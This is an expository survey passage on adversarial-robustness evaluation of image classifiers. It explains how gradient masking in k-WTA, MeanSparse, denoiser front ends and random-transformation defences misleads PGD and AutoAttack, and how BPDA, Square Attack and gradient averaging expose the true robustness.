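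The gradient at $x = 0.5$ does not show this. Only $h_1$ contributes to the score there, so the slope is +1, and PGD lowers the pixel to reduce the score. With a limit of 0.1, it ends at $x = 0.4$, where the score is 0.9 and the answer is still "cat". Every step reduces the score a little, so the attack appears to be working normally. FAB, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary, divides the score by the slope and gets 1.0, but the boundary is actually 0.01 away in the other direction.

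Xiao and colleagues intended these jumps. They say the gradient is undefined, whereas earlier defences only obscured it. But it is undefined only at the points where the winners change. Everywhere else the software returns the slope of the current piece, so a k-WTA network satisfies the rule about non-zero gradients.

They also proved that the jumps lie close together if a layer with random weights is wide enough. For an input of $m$ values, the width must be at least a constant times

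$$\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}.$$

Then, with very high probability, the set of winners changes for every input whose distance from the original, measured at right angles to it, is at least $\sqrt{\beta}$ times the original's length. Even with a constant of 1, the theorem would require a layer of more than 100 million values for a typical CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 0.031, far more than these networks have. Experiments show that the jumps are dense in ordinary networks too, but the theorem doesn't explain why. It also doesn't limit the number of adversarial perturbations. It only concerns how often the winners change, and a model that jumps more often may well make more mistakes.

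Xiao and colleagues found that the jumps did not disrupt training, even though training also follows gradients. They explain this with a second theorem: in a sufficiently wide layer, different training images have completely separate sets of winners, so the weights that matter for one image have no effect on another. In real networks the sets overlap somewhat, but each weight update changes the winners for only a few images. The training loss adds up over all the images, so individual jumps barely affect it.

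They argued that BPDA, which replaces a component that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, would fail as well. They knew of no smooth function close to k-WTA, and an attacker would have to use the approximation in every layer, so its errors would accumulate. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence without such a function and left the search for one to their readers.

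### From 52.4% to 7.40%

The original paper reports 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, with $\gamma = 0.1$. The same network with ReLU reached 46.3%. Each figure is the lowest accuracy across four gradient-based attacks of 20 to 40 iterations.

Xiao and colleagues knew that masked gradients were a possible explanation, so they tested whether an attack without access to the model's gradients did better. They built perturbations on a second, independently trained copy of a k-WTA network and transferred them to the first. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, accuracy was 67.2% under this transfer attack and 50.7% under the gradient attacks, so they concluded that the gradient attacks were stronger.

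The check was too weak to support that conclusion. According to Tramèr and colleagues, two networks that start training from different random weights can differ a lot internally, and even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such an attack can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. Xiao and colleagues hadn't tried any attack that queries the defended model and uses its outputs. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), an independent study of attacks without gradient access, also calls their transfer attack weak. The study included k-WTA because, if the original claim held, this would be the first defence in which gradient masking stopped attacks both with and without gradient access.

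AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. Croce and Hein ran each of AutoAttack's four attacks separately on a k-WTA DenseNet-121, with a perturbation limit of 0.031. The model's accuracy without an attack was 79.28%, compared with 81.6% in the original paper, so it was probably a separately trained copy.

| Attack on the k-WTA DenseNet-121 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28 |
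| FAB | 79.28 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99 |
| APGD, DLR | 32.34 |
| Square Attack | 20.44 |
| All four | 18.50 |
| APGD on cross-entropy and 30 runs of Square Attack | 7.40 |

FAB failed on every image, as we would expect from the one-pixel model. Square Attack was by far the strongest of the four attacks here, though it was the weakest on most CIFAR-10 models in the same study. It changes pixels by large amounts and compares the model's actual scores, so a misleading slope doesn't affect it. The jumps also help it, because they create misclassified inputs all around the original image, and a random search can find one by chance.

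When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, the number of surviving images fell from 1,850 to 740, which also suggests luck. Croce and Hein's results contain a smaller sign of this. They compared two versions of APGD on 36 models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. One version targets nine wrong classes in turn, and the other tries to leave the correct class from five random starts. The targeted version worked better on every model except k-WTA, where the version with random starts did better by about one point.

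This model led Croce and colleagues to add the Square Attack warning. They considered the standard evaluation a partial success, since it had already reduced the claimed 52.4% to 18.50%, and no other leaderboard entry carried the warning at that time.

The model's true robust accuracy may be lower than 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different k-WTA network, the adversarially trained ResNet-18, for which the original paper had claimed about 50%. They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and PGD seemed to find adversarial perturbations only by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction. It stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient on one plateau therefore contains no information about the loss on the next.

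Their remedy was to average the gradient over a neighbourhood much larger than a plateau. At each step they drew 10,000 random shifts $\delta_j$ from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was the size limit of 8/255, and used each shift in both directions:

$$g(x) \;\propto\; \sum_{j=1}^{10{,}000} \Big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j) + \nabla_x L(x-\delta_j)\Big].$$

This resembles EOT, except that the model makes no random choices and the attacker supplies the randomness.

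In the one-pixel model, averaging the slope over shifts with standard deviation 0.1 gives a negative value. About 46% of the shifted points lie above 0.51, where the second neuron wins and the slope is −2. The slope is +1 at the other 54%, so the average is about −0.38 and the sign has reversed. The attack now raises the pixel, and any step larger than 0.01 produces "dog".

Averaging gradients still misses the jumps, because no single gradient includes them. Comparing the model's scores at two points does include them. The score is 0.95 at $x = 0.45$ and −1.09 at $x = 0.55$, which gives a slope of about −20 instead of −0.38. Tramèr and colleagues had suggested an attack that estimates slopes from such differences. *Beware the Black-Box* criticizes them for never testing the suggestion experimentally, although Croce and Hein's result with Square Attack, which also uses only the scores, supports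 it.

The averaged attack ran for 100 steps, so it needed two million gradients per image, about a thousand times as many as AutoAttack computes. It reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 without adversarial training to 0% and that of the adversarially trained one to 0.16%. The same ResNet-18 with ReLU and adversarial training kept 43.6% under the original paper's attacks. Those attacks were not very strong, but ReLU doesn't block the gradients they use, and other adversarially trained ReLU networks have kept more than 40% under AutoAttack. So k-WTA almost certainly made the network less robust, probably because PGD can't find the worst perturbations of a k-WTA network, and adversarial training therefore trains it on easier images than an attacker will use. Thermometer encoding had undermined adversarial training in the same way two years earlier.

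### Replacing values near the mean

*MeanSparse* (2024) describes a much milder change. The designers take a model that somebody has already trained adversarially, leave its weights as they are, and add an operator at its activation functions. The idea is that small deviations of a feature from its average contribute little to the classification, while an attacker can exploit many of them at once. The operator removes them:

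$$M(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is one value inside the network, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the training images, and the designer chooses $\alpha$.

Suppose $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, so the threshold is 0.1. Then 0.93, 1.00 and 1.08 all become 1.00, and the derivative at each of them is zero. The value 1.30 stays the same, and the derivative there is 1. The output jumps by 0.1 at 0.9 and 1.1, the edges of the band around the mean.

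If a feature's values follow a normal distribution, about 16% lie within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. The operator blocks the gradient through those values and passes it through the other 84%. The gradient of the whole model is therefore incomplete but not zero, so AutoAttack's check for zero gradients does not trigger. The operator would also block some weight updates during training, which is a good reason to add it afterward.

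We can see the effect on an attack in a model with a single pixel, the feature $a = 2x$ and the score $M(a) - 0.85$, where a positive score again means "cat". At $x = 0.5$ the feature is exactly at its mean of 1. The score is 0.15 and the gradient is zero, so PGD stays where it is. BPDA uses the real operator to compute the score but treats its derivative as 1 on the backward pass, as if the operator did nothing. The slope is then 2, and the attack lowers the pixel in steps of 0.03:

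| Pixel | Feature before the operator | Feature after it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.03 |

The first step has no effect, the second moves the value out of the band, and the third changes the answer to "dog". The approximation is good because the operator never moves a value by more than 0.1. There was no such convenient replacement for k-WTA.

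The operator could make a model more robust in principle. If the attacker can only move a feature from 1.00 to 0.92, the operator erases the change. But a feature that moves from 1.08 to 1.12 changes by 0.04 without the operator and by 0.12 with it, because the output jumps from 1.00 to 1.12. The operator suppresses changes inside the band and can enlarge those that cross its edge. To measure which effect is larger on a real network, we need an attack that gets past the missing derivatives.

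RobustBench lists such a test for three MeanSparse models, two in its CIFAR-10 table and one in its table for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The attack was APGD with BPDA, run with both of APGD's losses. The figures below are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Base model, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA | Apparent gain | Change after BPDA |
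|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 | +2.11 | −0.42 |

In every row, MeanSparse's apparent gain becomes a small loss. The comparison is slightly unfair to MeanSparse, because its models faced an additional attack designed for them and the base models did not. On CIFAR-100, a different attack, MALT, has since lowered the base model's figure too, but only from 42.67% to 42.66%. The losses of 0.42 and 0.61 points amount to 42 and 61 test images, and a more thorough attack on the base models might shrink them. The loss of 2.13 points is harder to explain this way.

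These few points change which model ranks first, because RobustBench sorts its tables by the best known robust accuracy. In April 2026, the stronger CIFAR-10 model with MeanSparse was second, directly behind its own base model, and the other was seventh. Ranked by their AutoAttack scores, they would have been first and third. The CIFAR-100 model with MeanSparse was also second behind its base model, and would also have been first by its AutoAttack score. The k-WTA model's score fell by eleven points, but it ranks 94th of 99 with either score.

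*MeanSparse* presents the rise from 71.07% to 72.08% as a new robustness record. The MeanSparse team doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the BPDA figures.

### Why the warning caught only one of them

RobustBench has a column that flags entries whose AutoAttack score is potentially unreliable. The k-WTA entry is flagged, but none of the three MeanSparse entries are, even though the adjacent column shows that BPDA lowered each MeanSparse score by more than two points. A reader who relies on the flag alone would therefore trust MeanSparse scores that are too high.

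The warning depends on Square Attack, a random search, finding images that the gradient attacks missed. On the k-WTA model, the gradients were so misleading that random search worked better. MeanSparse blocks only part of the gradient, so the gradient attacks probably still worked better than random search. MeanSparse can also hinder random search. Square Attack keeps a change only if the scores improve, and MeanSparse removes part of that improvement when a small square moves some features within their bands.

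If the missing mark means that AutoAttack printed no warning, Square Attack found at most 20 new images on each of the three leaderboard models. BPDA then found 218, 314 and 253. Breaking these images probably requires a perturbation of nearly the maximum size in a precise direction, which 5,000 random tries rarely find. On the adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy is nine points higher under Square Attack alone than under the full AutoAttack. On a similar model, gradient masking could hide several points' worth of these difficult images before random search found enough of them to trigger the warning.

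## A differentiable, deterministic model that still defeats gradient attacks

K-winners-take-all and MeanSparse mislead gradient attacks because their activation functions are discontinuous. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, misled these attacks even more with standard components. Their model is differentiable, gives the same output on every run and contains no loop, so it meets all three of RobustBench's conditions. One version kept 41.0% accuracy under full AutoAttack but only 15.2% under a simple transfer attack.

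### A denoiser in front of a frozen classifier

The model is an ordinary image classifier, the backbone, with a small network in front of it. This front end is DnCNN, a convolutional network that other researchers designed to remove Gaussian noise from photographs. The front end $d$ takes an image $x$ and returns an image of the same size, which the backbone $h$ then classifies, so the whole model computes $h(d(x))$.

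DnCNN has a skip connection, a path that carries the input around the layers and adds it to their output. The front end therefore computes $d(x) = x + g(x)$, where $g$ is the correction the layers produce. Designers use skip connections because they help gradients travel through deep networks. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) splits the gradient of such a network into separate paths.

 For this model the split is

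$$\nabla_x L = \nabla_z L + J_g^{\top}\,\nabla_z L, \qquad z = d(x),$$

where $J_g$ contains the derivatives of the correction. The first term is the backbone's own gradient, which passes through unchanged. Nothing in the front end rounds its input or makes it jump, so we would expect PGD to work about as well as it does on the backbone alone.

Boytsov and colleagues trained the front end adversarially and kept the backbone's weights frozen. They used a learning rate of about one millionth and at most one pass through the training images, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually takes dozens. The recipe worked every time they tried it, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with several sizes of ResNet and a newer type of network, the vision transformer.

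### What each attack finds

The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 random CIFAR-10 test images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The backbones in this experiment had only ordinary training. A dash means Boytsov and colleagues skipped the attack because plain PGD had already broken the model.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with front end | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with front end |
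|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91 | 91 | 97 | 97 |
| PGD | 0 | 88 | 0 | 96 |
| APGD and FAB | – | 75 | – | 85 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PGD with estimated slopes | 3 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| PGD with BPDA | – | 0 | – | 0 |

PGD, run for 50 steps from each of five starting points, fooled the models with a front end on almost no images. BPDA fooled the ResNet-18 on every image with ten steps from five starting points. The attacker only has to treat the front end as the identity function when computing the gradient. The backbone's gradient is usually taken at $d(x)$, but Boytsov and colleagues took it at $x$ itself, so the front end had no influence on the gradient.

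Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, reduces accuracy to 1% with or without the front end. So the front end probably changes the scores very little, although it changes the gradient a lot. PGD with estimated slopes also supports this. It replaces the gradient with differences between the model's outputs at nearby points, and it works almost equally well on both versions.

A small change to the three-pixel cat model shows how this can happen. Its score is $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 0.3$, and the image $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ is a cat. Suppose a front end first passes each pixel through

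$$d(x) = x - 0.002\,\sin\big(1000\,(x - 0.5)\big).$$

This moves a pixel by at most 0.002. But the slope of $d$ is $1 - 2\cos(1000(x-0.5))$, which is −1 at 0.5, so the gradient at the original image points in exactly the wrong direction. PGD's first step of 0.03 raises the first and third pixels and lowers the second. At the new point the slope is about +0.69, so the gradient points the right way again and the second step returns to the original image. The attack alternates between these two images forever. With BPDA, the attack reaches "dog" on the third step, as it did without the front end. The skip connection contributes the 1 in the slope, but even a tiny correction can outweigh it if the correction is steep enough.

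AutoAttack would still give roughly the right score for the ResNet-18 in the table, because it includes Square Attack. It would also print its warning that Square Attack had outperformed the gradient attacks.

### Where the full AutoAttack fails

The score is no longer correct when the backbone was adversarially trained. Boytsov and colleagues trained three such models with different perturbation limits and attacked all of them at 8/255. The middle columns show the accuracy left after each stage of AutoAttack. For the transfer attack, they ran APGD on the backbone alone and tested the resulting images on the whole model.

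| Training limit | No attack | After APGD and FAB | After Square Attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| 4/255 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 56.4 | 32.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.8 | 43.6 |

The first model classified 476 of the 500 images correctly without an attack. The gradient attacks broke 14 of them and Square Attack broke another 257, which left 205. Only 76 survived the transfer attack. AutoAttack therefore overstates this model's robust accuracy by at least 26 percentage points, a much larger error than for k-winners-take-all or MeanSparse.

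Adversarial training probably makes the difference because it removes the easiest adversarial perturbations. Those that remain need a more precise direction, and random search is bad at finding them. This hardly matters on an ordinary adversarially trained model, since gradient attacks find them. Here the front end has disabled the gradient attacks, which leaves only Square Attack, a random search.

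The Square Attack warning would appear for all three models, so a careful user would know from it that the scores were unreliable, but not how unreliable. The three rules would not exclude any of these models.

The samples are small, but the gap is much larger than the sampling error. Boytsov and colleagues report 41.0 ± 4.3% and 15.2 ± 3.2% and call these 99% confidence intervals, but for 500 images those widths correspond to 95% intervals. The 99% intervals would be about ± 5.7 and ± 4.1, and they still don't overlap. These intervals only account for which images were sampled, and a stronger attack could still lower the 15.2%.

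### Choosing among three models at random

Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles, which use one of three models, chosen at random, for each prediction or gradient computation. RobustBench doesn't accept random models, but people do run AutoAttack on them. Boytsov and colleagues say they had done so themselves without knowing that it could fail.

The CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 separate the effect of the random choice from that of the front end:

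| Model | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, no front end | 0 | 1 | – |
| Single, front end | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice of three, no front ends | 2 | 76 | – |
| Random choice of three, front ends | 89 | 74 | 3 |

Of the two attacks, the random choice stops only Square Attack and the front end stops only PGD. A model with both components resists both attacks, even though it has almost no robustness.

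Square Attack has trouble with the random choice because it compares scores from different runs. Suppose the three models give "cat" scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the same image, and a new square would lower all three by 0.01. Once the attack has drawn the first model and recorded 0.2 as its best result, it keeps the new square only if it draws the first model again, which happens a third of the time. If it eventually fools the first model, it stops, although the other two may still answer correctly.

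PGD works much better, even without averaging its gradients, which surprised Boytsov and colleagues. They found that the three networks were so similar that a perturbation built from a mixture of their gradients fooled all of them. But this requires useful gradients, which the front ends remove.

The effect is largest with adversarially trained backbones. For the ensemble trained at 2/255, accuracy was 94.4% without an attack and 92.4% after AutoAttack's version for random models. A user who followed AutoAttack's advice would stop there. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack, which broke only eight more images and lowered accuracy to 90.8%. That is far above the best score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, but the transfer attack reduced accuracy to 18.2%.

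Ensembles without any adversarially trained backbone would also have looked competitive. Under the same combination of attacks, ensembles with vision transformer backbones kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet, compared with 71.1%, 42.7% and 59.6% for the best leaderboard entries that Boytsov and colleagues list. Under BPDA, the three ensembles' accuracy fell to 1%, 3% and 0%.

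The ImageNet test used only 200 images and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Without front ends, Square Attack reduced both a single ResNet-18 and a random ensemble of three to 2% accuracy, so the random choice didn't help. Perhaps the three backbones were copies of the same ready-made network, in which case choosing among them changes nothing. With three front ends, the ensemble kept 48% accuracy.

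An attacker who can't see the weights can't use BPDA on this model, so a random ensemble may have some value outside RobustBench's white-box setting. In the final version of the paper, published in 2025, Boytsov and colleagues discuss whether such an ensemble could be a practical defence.

### A control without front ends

These results could mean that AutoAttack can't handle random ensembles. To check, Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles without front ends from a ResNet-152, a wide ResNet and a vision transformer, all adversarially trained. They chose different kinds of network so that a perturbation made for one would be less likely to fool the others.

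| Training limit | PGD on each network separately, average | PGD on the ensemble | AutoAttack on the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30 | 64 | 29 |
| 4/255 | 47 | 67 | 42 |
| 8/255 | 52 | 64 | 47 |

Plain PGD now overestimates robustness badly, because each step follows the gradient of only one network. AutoAttack avoids this by averaging 20 gradients per step, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of missing any of the three networks. Its robustness estimates are slightly below the average for the separate networks.

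Some of that last difference may arise because AutoAttack drops an image after a single wrong answer from a random model. But the control makes it unlikely that randomness alone explains the 90.8%. The control is also relevant to RobustBench's rule against random models, because AutoAttack handled these ensembles reasonably well but failed when the random models also had misleading gradients.

### Evidence for gradient masking, and the missing cause

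Boytsov and colleagues attribute the front end's effect to gradient masking. BPDA's success is strong evidence for this, because it finds adversarial perturbations where PGD finds none. They also raised the perturbation limit to 1, which lets an attacker replace any image with any other. Accuracy should then fall to zero, but the models with front ends never reached zero measured accuracy. Athalye and colleagues had listed this as a warning sign.

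Another sign is that attacks that didn't use the model's gradients did better than attacks that did. In a sample of 2,000 images, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without a front end had 42% accuracy under standard PGD and 53% under PGD with estimated gradients. An ordinary ResNet-18 with the front end had 88% accuracy under standard PGD but only 5% when the gradients were estimated.

Researchers still use this comparison to test for masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from outputs, and infers from PGD's better results that all but one type of model in the study have no masking. But the test can miss masking, as it does with the random ensemble trained at 2/255. The ensemble's gradients are badly masked, yet adding Square Attack lowers its score by only 1.6 points because the random choice also interferes with Square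 Attack.

Numerical errors can also cause masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-reading networks so confident that floating-point arithmetic produced gradients of zero. Boytsov and colleagues checked for such problems by recording gradients during 50 steps of PGD on models with a ResNet-152 backbone, with and without the front end. They found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10–30% of the gradient values were below 0.01 in size, but the front end made the extreme values more extreme by a factor of 10 to 100.

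That rules out the simplest explanations, but Boytsov and colleagues don't explain how the training produces misleading gradients. The larger extremes they recorded in gradient size would fit a small, steep correction like the one in the three-pixel example. In that example, however, the gradient's size is normal and only its direction is wrong.

The training method may be responsible. Adversarial training rewards the front end for reducing the loss on images that PGD has altered. The front end can do this by repairing the images or by making PGD produce weaker perturbations. With a frozen backbone and such a small learning rate, weakening PGD may be much easier.

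Something similar can happen to an ordinary network. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines a popular form of adversarial training that penalises a network for giving different outputs on the original and altered images. Li, Liang and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 repeatedly, changing only the random seed. One run had 24.41% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.72% and 10.42%, so a designer who relied on PGD would have picked the worse network. At these settings, seven out of ten runs showed signs of masking. In one of these runs, the network sometimes classified altered training images better than the originals, which suggests that it had overfitted to the attack used in training.

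Adversarial training isn't the only way to get this effect. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained a small network by letting it guess the class and rewarding correct guesses. Its accuracy under PGD was 55.77%, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training. Under APGD, the accuracies were almost equal, at 16.71% and 15.42%. Perturbations generated on the ordinarily trained network reduced the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%.

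Zou and colleagues also measured how closely the direction of each gradient during the attack matched the previous one, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The value was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and about −0.2 for the other, so PGD's steps on the second network partly undid each other, as in the three-pixel example. The same measurement on Boytsov and colleagues' models would show whether their front ends work this way too.

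## Random changes to the input, and what robust accuracy means for a random model

Boytsov and colleagues' random ensembles pick one of three networks for each prediction. A more common random defence uses a single network and changes the image before classifying it. It may resize, crop or rotate the image, or add noise, with new random settings on every run. RobustBench excludes these models partly because "robust accuracy" can mean several things for them.

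### Three ways to score one attacked image

Suppose an attacker has altered an image so that the model misclassifies it on 30% of runs. If we run the model once, the image counts as correct with probability 0.7. If we require ten correct answers in a row, the probability falls to $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$. If we take a majority vote, the probability rises to 0.92 with 11 runs and to more than 0.9999 with 101 runs.

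Let $p(x')$ be the probability that one run gives the correct class for the altered image $x'$. The attacker has to choose $x'$ before the model draws its random settings. Robust accuracy is then the average, over the test images, of one of these quantities:

| Score | Value for one image | Attacker or system it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | $\min p(x')$ | An attacker with one attempt |
| $N$ correct runs | $\min p(x')^N$ | An attacker who can retry $N$ times |
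| Majority vote | 1 if $\min p(x') > 1/2$, otherwise 0 | A system that runs the model many times per decision |

The last row is for two classes. With more classes, the correct one only has to be the most common answer.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, use the single-run score. Their attacker knows everything about the model but can't predict or influence the random draw. This score would suit a camera that photographs each person only once. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly until the attack succeeds, as someone might with an upload filter. They call this the "Nag Factor". The retry score is very strict because it also counts ordinary mistakes. If a model classifies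 an unaltered image correctly on 99% of runs, the probability that it gets all of 100 attempts right is only 0.37.

Voting makes the model nearly deterministic, so an attacker gains almost nothing by retrying, but every decision takes many runs. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test must average over the model's randomness. With only a few runs, an image that the model classifies correctly on average may by chance count as a successful attack.

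The choice of score changes published figures. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, and scored it both on one run per image and on the average of 50 runs. Averaging raised the accuracy on unaltered images from 85.69% to 92.94% and lowered the robust accuracy from 40.20% to 35.29%. Averaging pushes an image's chance of a correct answer towards 1 if it starts above one half, as it does for most unaltered images, and towards 0 if it starts below, as it does for most successfully attacked ones.

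Even "the average" is ambiguous. Suppose the model chooses between "cat" and "dog", and gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 on 70% of runs and 0.01 on the other 30%. A majority vote gives "cat", but the average probability of "cat" is 0.42, so averaging the probabilities gives "dog".

### How noise spoils the gradient

PGD under the $\ell_\infty$ limit follows the sign of each pixel's gradient, which varies from run to run in a random model. Let the gradient's mean be $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$. EOT averages $n$ gradients, which reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the average has the right sign with probability

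$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\,\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take a pixel whose mean gradient is one tenth of its standard deviation. One sample gives the right sign about 54% of the time, 20 samples 67%, and 200 samples 92%. Reaching 99% takes about 540.

AutoAttack's version for random models uses 20 samples per step, so about 67% of pixels like this one move the right way at each step and 33% move the wrong way. The net progress is about a third of what an exact gradient would give. The attack runs 100 steps on each of two losses, so an image that survives takes 4,000 gradients. With 200 samples per step, 92% of these pixels would move the right way, but the image would take 40,000 gradients. If the mean were one hundredth of the standard deviation, reaching 92% would take 20,000 samples per step, or four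 million gradients for one image.

Noise also interferes with APGD's automatic step size. APGD shrinks its steps when the measured loss rises on fewer than three quarters of them. When noise dominates, the loss rises on only about half, so APGD keeps shrinking its steps whether or not it is making progress.

*DRIFT* (2025) directly tests the effect of the number of samples by attacking its random defence with PGD, averaging 5, 10 or 20 gradients per step. More samples lowered the robust accuracy at every perturbation limit. At 8/255, going from 5 to 20 samples lowered it by about 19 points, with 6.34 of those points lost between 10 and 20 samples. The accuracy might well have kept falling beyond 20. Designers still often use fewer than 20 samples. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a random model under 100 steps of PGD, with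 five gradients averaged per step. It also ran AutoAttack's random version, Square Attack and transfer attacks, but the accuracy under PGD was still falling as the number of steps grew.

An attacker can also spread the averaging over many small steps. Suppose the attacker takes 200 steps with one gradient each, and the steps are so small that the true gradient hardly changes. About 54% of the steps move the pixel in the right direction, and the pixel has about an 87% chance of ending up on the right side of its starting point. A single step based on the average of 200 gradients has a 92% chance of going in the right direction and takes the same computation, so explicit averaging adds surprisingly little here.

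### Old defences that fall without averaging

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found this effect in published defences. They took five defences that Athalye and colleagues or Tramèr and colleagues had broken using averaged gradients. They kept the original attack code, reduced the number of samples per step to one, and adjusted the number and size of the steps. The table shows four of the five.

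| Defence | Gradients with averaging | Success (%) | Gradients without averaging | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, input transformations | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Xie and colleagues, random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Dhillon and colleagues, random pruning of activations | 500 × 10 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Roth and colleagues, statistical test for altered images | 100 × 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

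Against random resizing, the attack without averaging needed 150 times fewer gradients. Against the fifth defence, k-winners-take-all, an attack of 40,000 steps with one gradient per step succeeded on 98.4% of images. That model is deterministic, so we can learn little about randomness from this result.

Gao and colleagues also built a simple defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images, an attack using 10 steps with five gradients per step succeeded every time, as did one using 50 steps with one gradient per step. They concluded that most of these defences lack enough randomness to stop even a standard attack. An ordinary iterative attack already averages over the random settings across its steps.

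Averaging gradients did help when the noise was larger. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet images and tried to make the model choose a particular wrong class. Using 1,000 gradients per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps and averaged ten gradients at each, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one gradient each.

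These results weaken one argument for RobustBench's rule against randomness, since many random defences barely hinder an attacker who runs enough steps. But an evaluator doesn't know in advance whether a particular defence is one of them.

### A defence that AutoAttack barely touched

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) studied BaRT, the Barrage of Random Transforms, a defence with far more randomness. BaRT applies randomly selected changes, such as rotation, blurring, noise and JPEG compression, in random order. Its designers had reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences.

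Some of these changes have no usable gradient, so the designers used BPDA, training a small network to imitate each change. The imitations were sometimes poor. For example, each output pixel depends only on input pixels within about 11 places, so the network can't imitate a crop that moves pixels much further. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their own copy of BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with a limit of 16/255. Accuracy was 52.32% under BPDA with the imitation networks, 36.49% when the attack treated every change as the identity function, and 25.24% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed.

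To separate the effect of randomness from that of missing gradients, they then built a version with only differentiable changes and tuned it to be as robust as possible. The table shows its accuracy in per cent, with adversarial perturbations limited to 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.04 | 81.12 |
| AutoAttack, standard version with 10 gradients averaged | 85.46 | 61.13 |
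| PGD with EOT | 70.79 | 33.83 |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.34 | 29.91 |

AutoAttack's random version, which uses 20 samples, left accuracy on Imagenette at 88.62%. AutoAttack recommends this version for random models, but it lowered accuracy by less than half a point, when a better attack could lower it by more than 80 points.

The better attack mainly reduces the noise in the gradient. Ordinary EOT computes the cross-entropy loss separately for each run and averages the gradients. A run where the model is very confident contributes almost nothing, so a few uncertain runs can dominate the average. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the logits over the runs and used the gap between the best wrong class and the correct class as the loss. They gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, because these agreed better between runs. They also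 added momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps and so draws on more samples. Adding momentum alone lowered the accuracy under attack from 51% to 23%. Even the full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before the accuracy began to level off.

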